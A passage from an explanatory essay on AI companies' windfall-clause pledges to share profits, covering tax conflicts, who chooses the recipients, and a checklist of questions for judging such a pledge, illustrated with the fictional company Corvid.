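A promise made early can conflict with later taxes. The windfall clause counts profits before income tax. If a future government taxed those profits at 60% and allowed no deduction for the donation, a company in the clause's top bracket would owe $1.10 on every extra dollar it earned, 60 cents in tax and 50 cents under the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues foresaw some conflict with taxes and suggested that an independent body decide when a fair new tax should replace the clause. That would also let a company bind itself now without giving Congress a reason to do nothing.

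Profits may also be the wrong thing to measure, because a company can earn enormous sums and show little profit by reinvesting them. Its market value is harder to understate without angering shareholders, but a valuable company may have no cash, a problem that paying in shares also solves.

A company can fix the percentage it will give and reasonably leave open how recipients will get it, since nobody knows whether displaced workers in 2040 will need training, cash or something else. Later changes should need the consent of someone other than the company, because otherwise it could pay whatever it likes.

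### Who chooses the recipients

A gift can be credible and still leave a few rich people deciding what everyone else needs. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* gives the example of a chief executive who owns 10% of a company and can normally spend 10% of its profits. If the company gives away half its profits, the chief executive keeps only 5% but may direct another 50% to causes they like. Part of the gift may also be tax-deductible, so taxpayers would help pay for choices they didn't make.

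The original proposal was more careful than this suggests, since the money would go to a separate distributor. O'Keefe and colleagues discussed letting the public elect some of the distributor's managers, or letting ordinary people sue over how it spent the money. But somebody has to design the distributor, and a company won't sign unless it likes the design.

Anthropic hadn't settled these questions when it announced its fund. In *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026), Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but warned against the "arrogance" of earlier technology magnates who assumed that success in business had made them wise about giving. He also said the plan was "so abstract" that it was hard to discuss.

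Equal cash payments leave the giver the least discretion. Under one version of the windfall clause, a trust would hold the money for everyone alive. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes a later plan to pay the poorest people first and gradually raise the minimum income. The $488 billion in the earlier example would come to $61 each for 8 billion people, or $488 each for the poorest billion.

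A national tax is more democratic for the people who can vote on it, but it leaves out everyone else. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) argues that democratic institutions should justify who gets the money, but also that the country taxing an AI company isn't the only one with a claim on its profits, which may depend on workers, users and data elsewhere. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) notes that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called for a global fund for AI. Until one exists, private giving may be the only way much of the money reaches poor countries. That is a good reason to accept it, but not to let the givers choose every recipient.

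### Questions for a new statement

These questions apply to any endorsement or pledge:

1. How much would the speaker or the company give, and by when?
2. What would that cost if the speaker's own forecasts came true?
3. Who could make them pay?
4. Who could change or cancel the promise?
5. If it depends on rivals or on Congress, what has the speaker done to bring them along?
6. Who chooses the recipients?

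Suppose Dana Reyes runs Corvid, a fictional AI company with $40 billion in yearly revenue. She tells a conference that AI companies should share their gains with everyone. She has not yet answered any of the questions.

She then writes that every large AI company, including Corvid, should pay 3% of its revenue to the public from 2028. Corvid would owe $1.2 billion a year, or $12 billion if its revenue grew tenfold, as she forecasts. People can now tell if she backs down, but Corvid owes nothing unless Congress acts.

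Next, Corvid reports that it is lobbying "in support" of a bill with that rate, and it leaves a trade association that opposes the bill. If these steps raise the bill's chance of passing by 5 percentage points, their expected cost to Corvid is about $60 million a year at its present revenue. Reyes or her successor could still withdraw the support at any time.

So Corvid signs a ten-year contract with an independent trust. It will pay the 3% itself if three of its four named rivals sign by the end of 2027, and 1% if they don't. The contract ends if Congress passes a tax at least as high. If its rivals refuse, Corvid must still pay a third as much.

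Corvid might still refuse to pay and risk a lawsuit. To prevent this, it deposits $8 billion of its shares with an outside agent, who will hand them to the trust if Corvid defaults. At its present revenue, Corvid would save at most about $7.4 billion in today's money by never paying, which is less than the value of the shares it would lose. If its revenue grew faster than its share price, it would have to add more shares. It also changes its charter so that it can't merge or sell its main business unless the new owner takes on the contract, and it gives the trust a special share that can block any change to that rule.

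Reyes still has to choose the recipients. She first proposes an equal payment to each of the country's 250 million adults, but the full $1.2 billion would give them only $4.80 each. The same money could pay $12,000 each to 100,000 people who had lost their jobs. She would have a panel of citizens chosen by lottery decide who qualified, and give rejected applicants a right to appeal.

If Congress then passes the 3% tax, the contract ends, the agent returns Corvid's shares, and the rivals that refused to sign have to pay as well.
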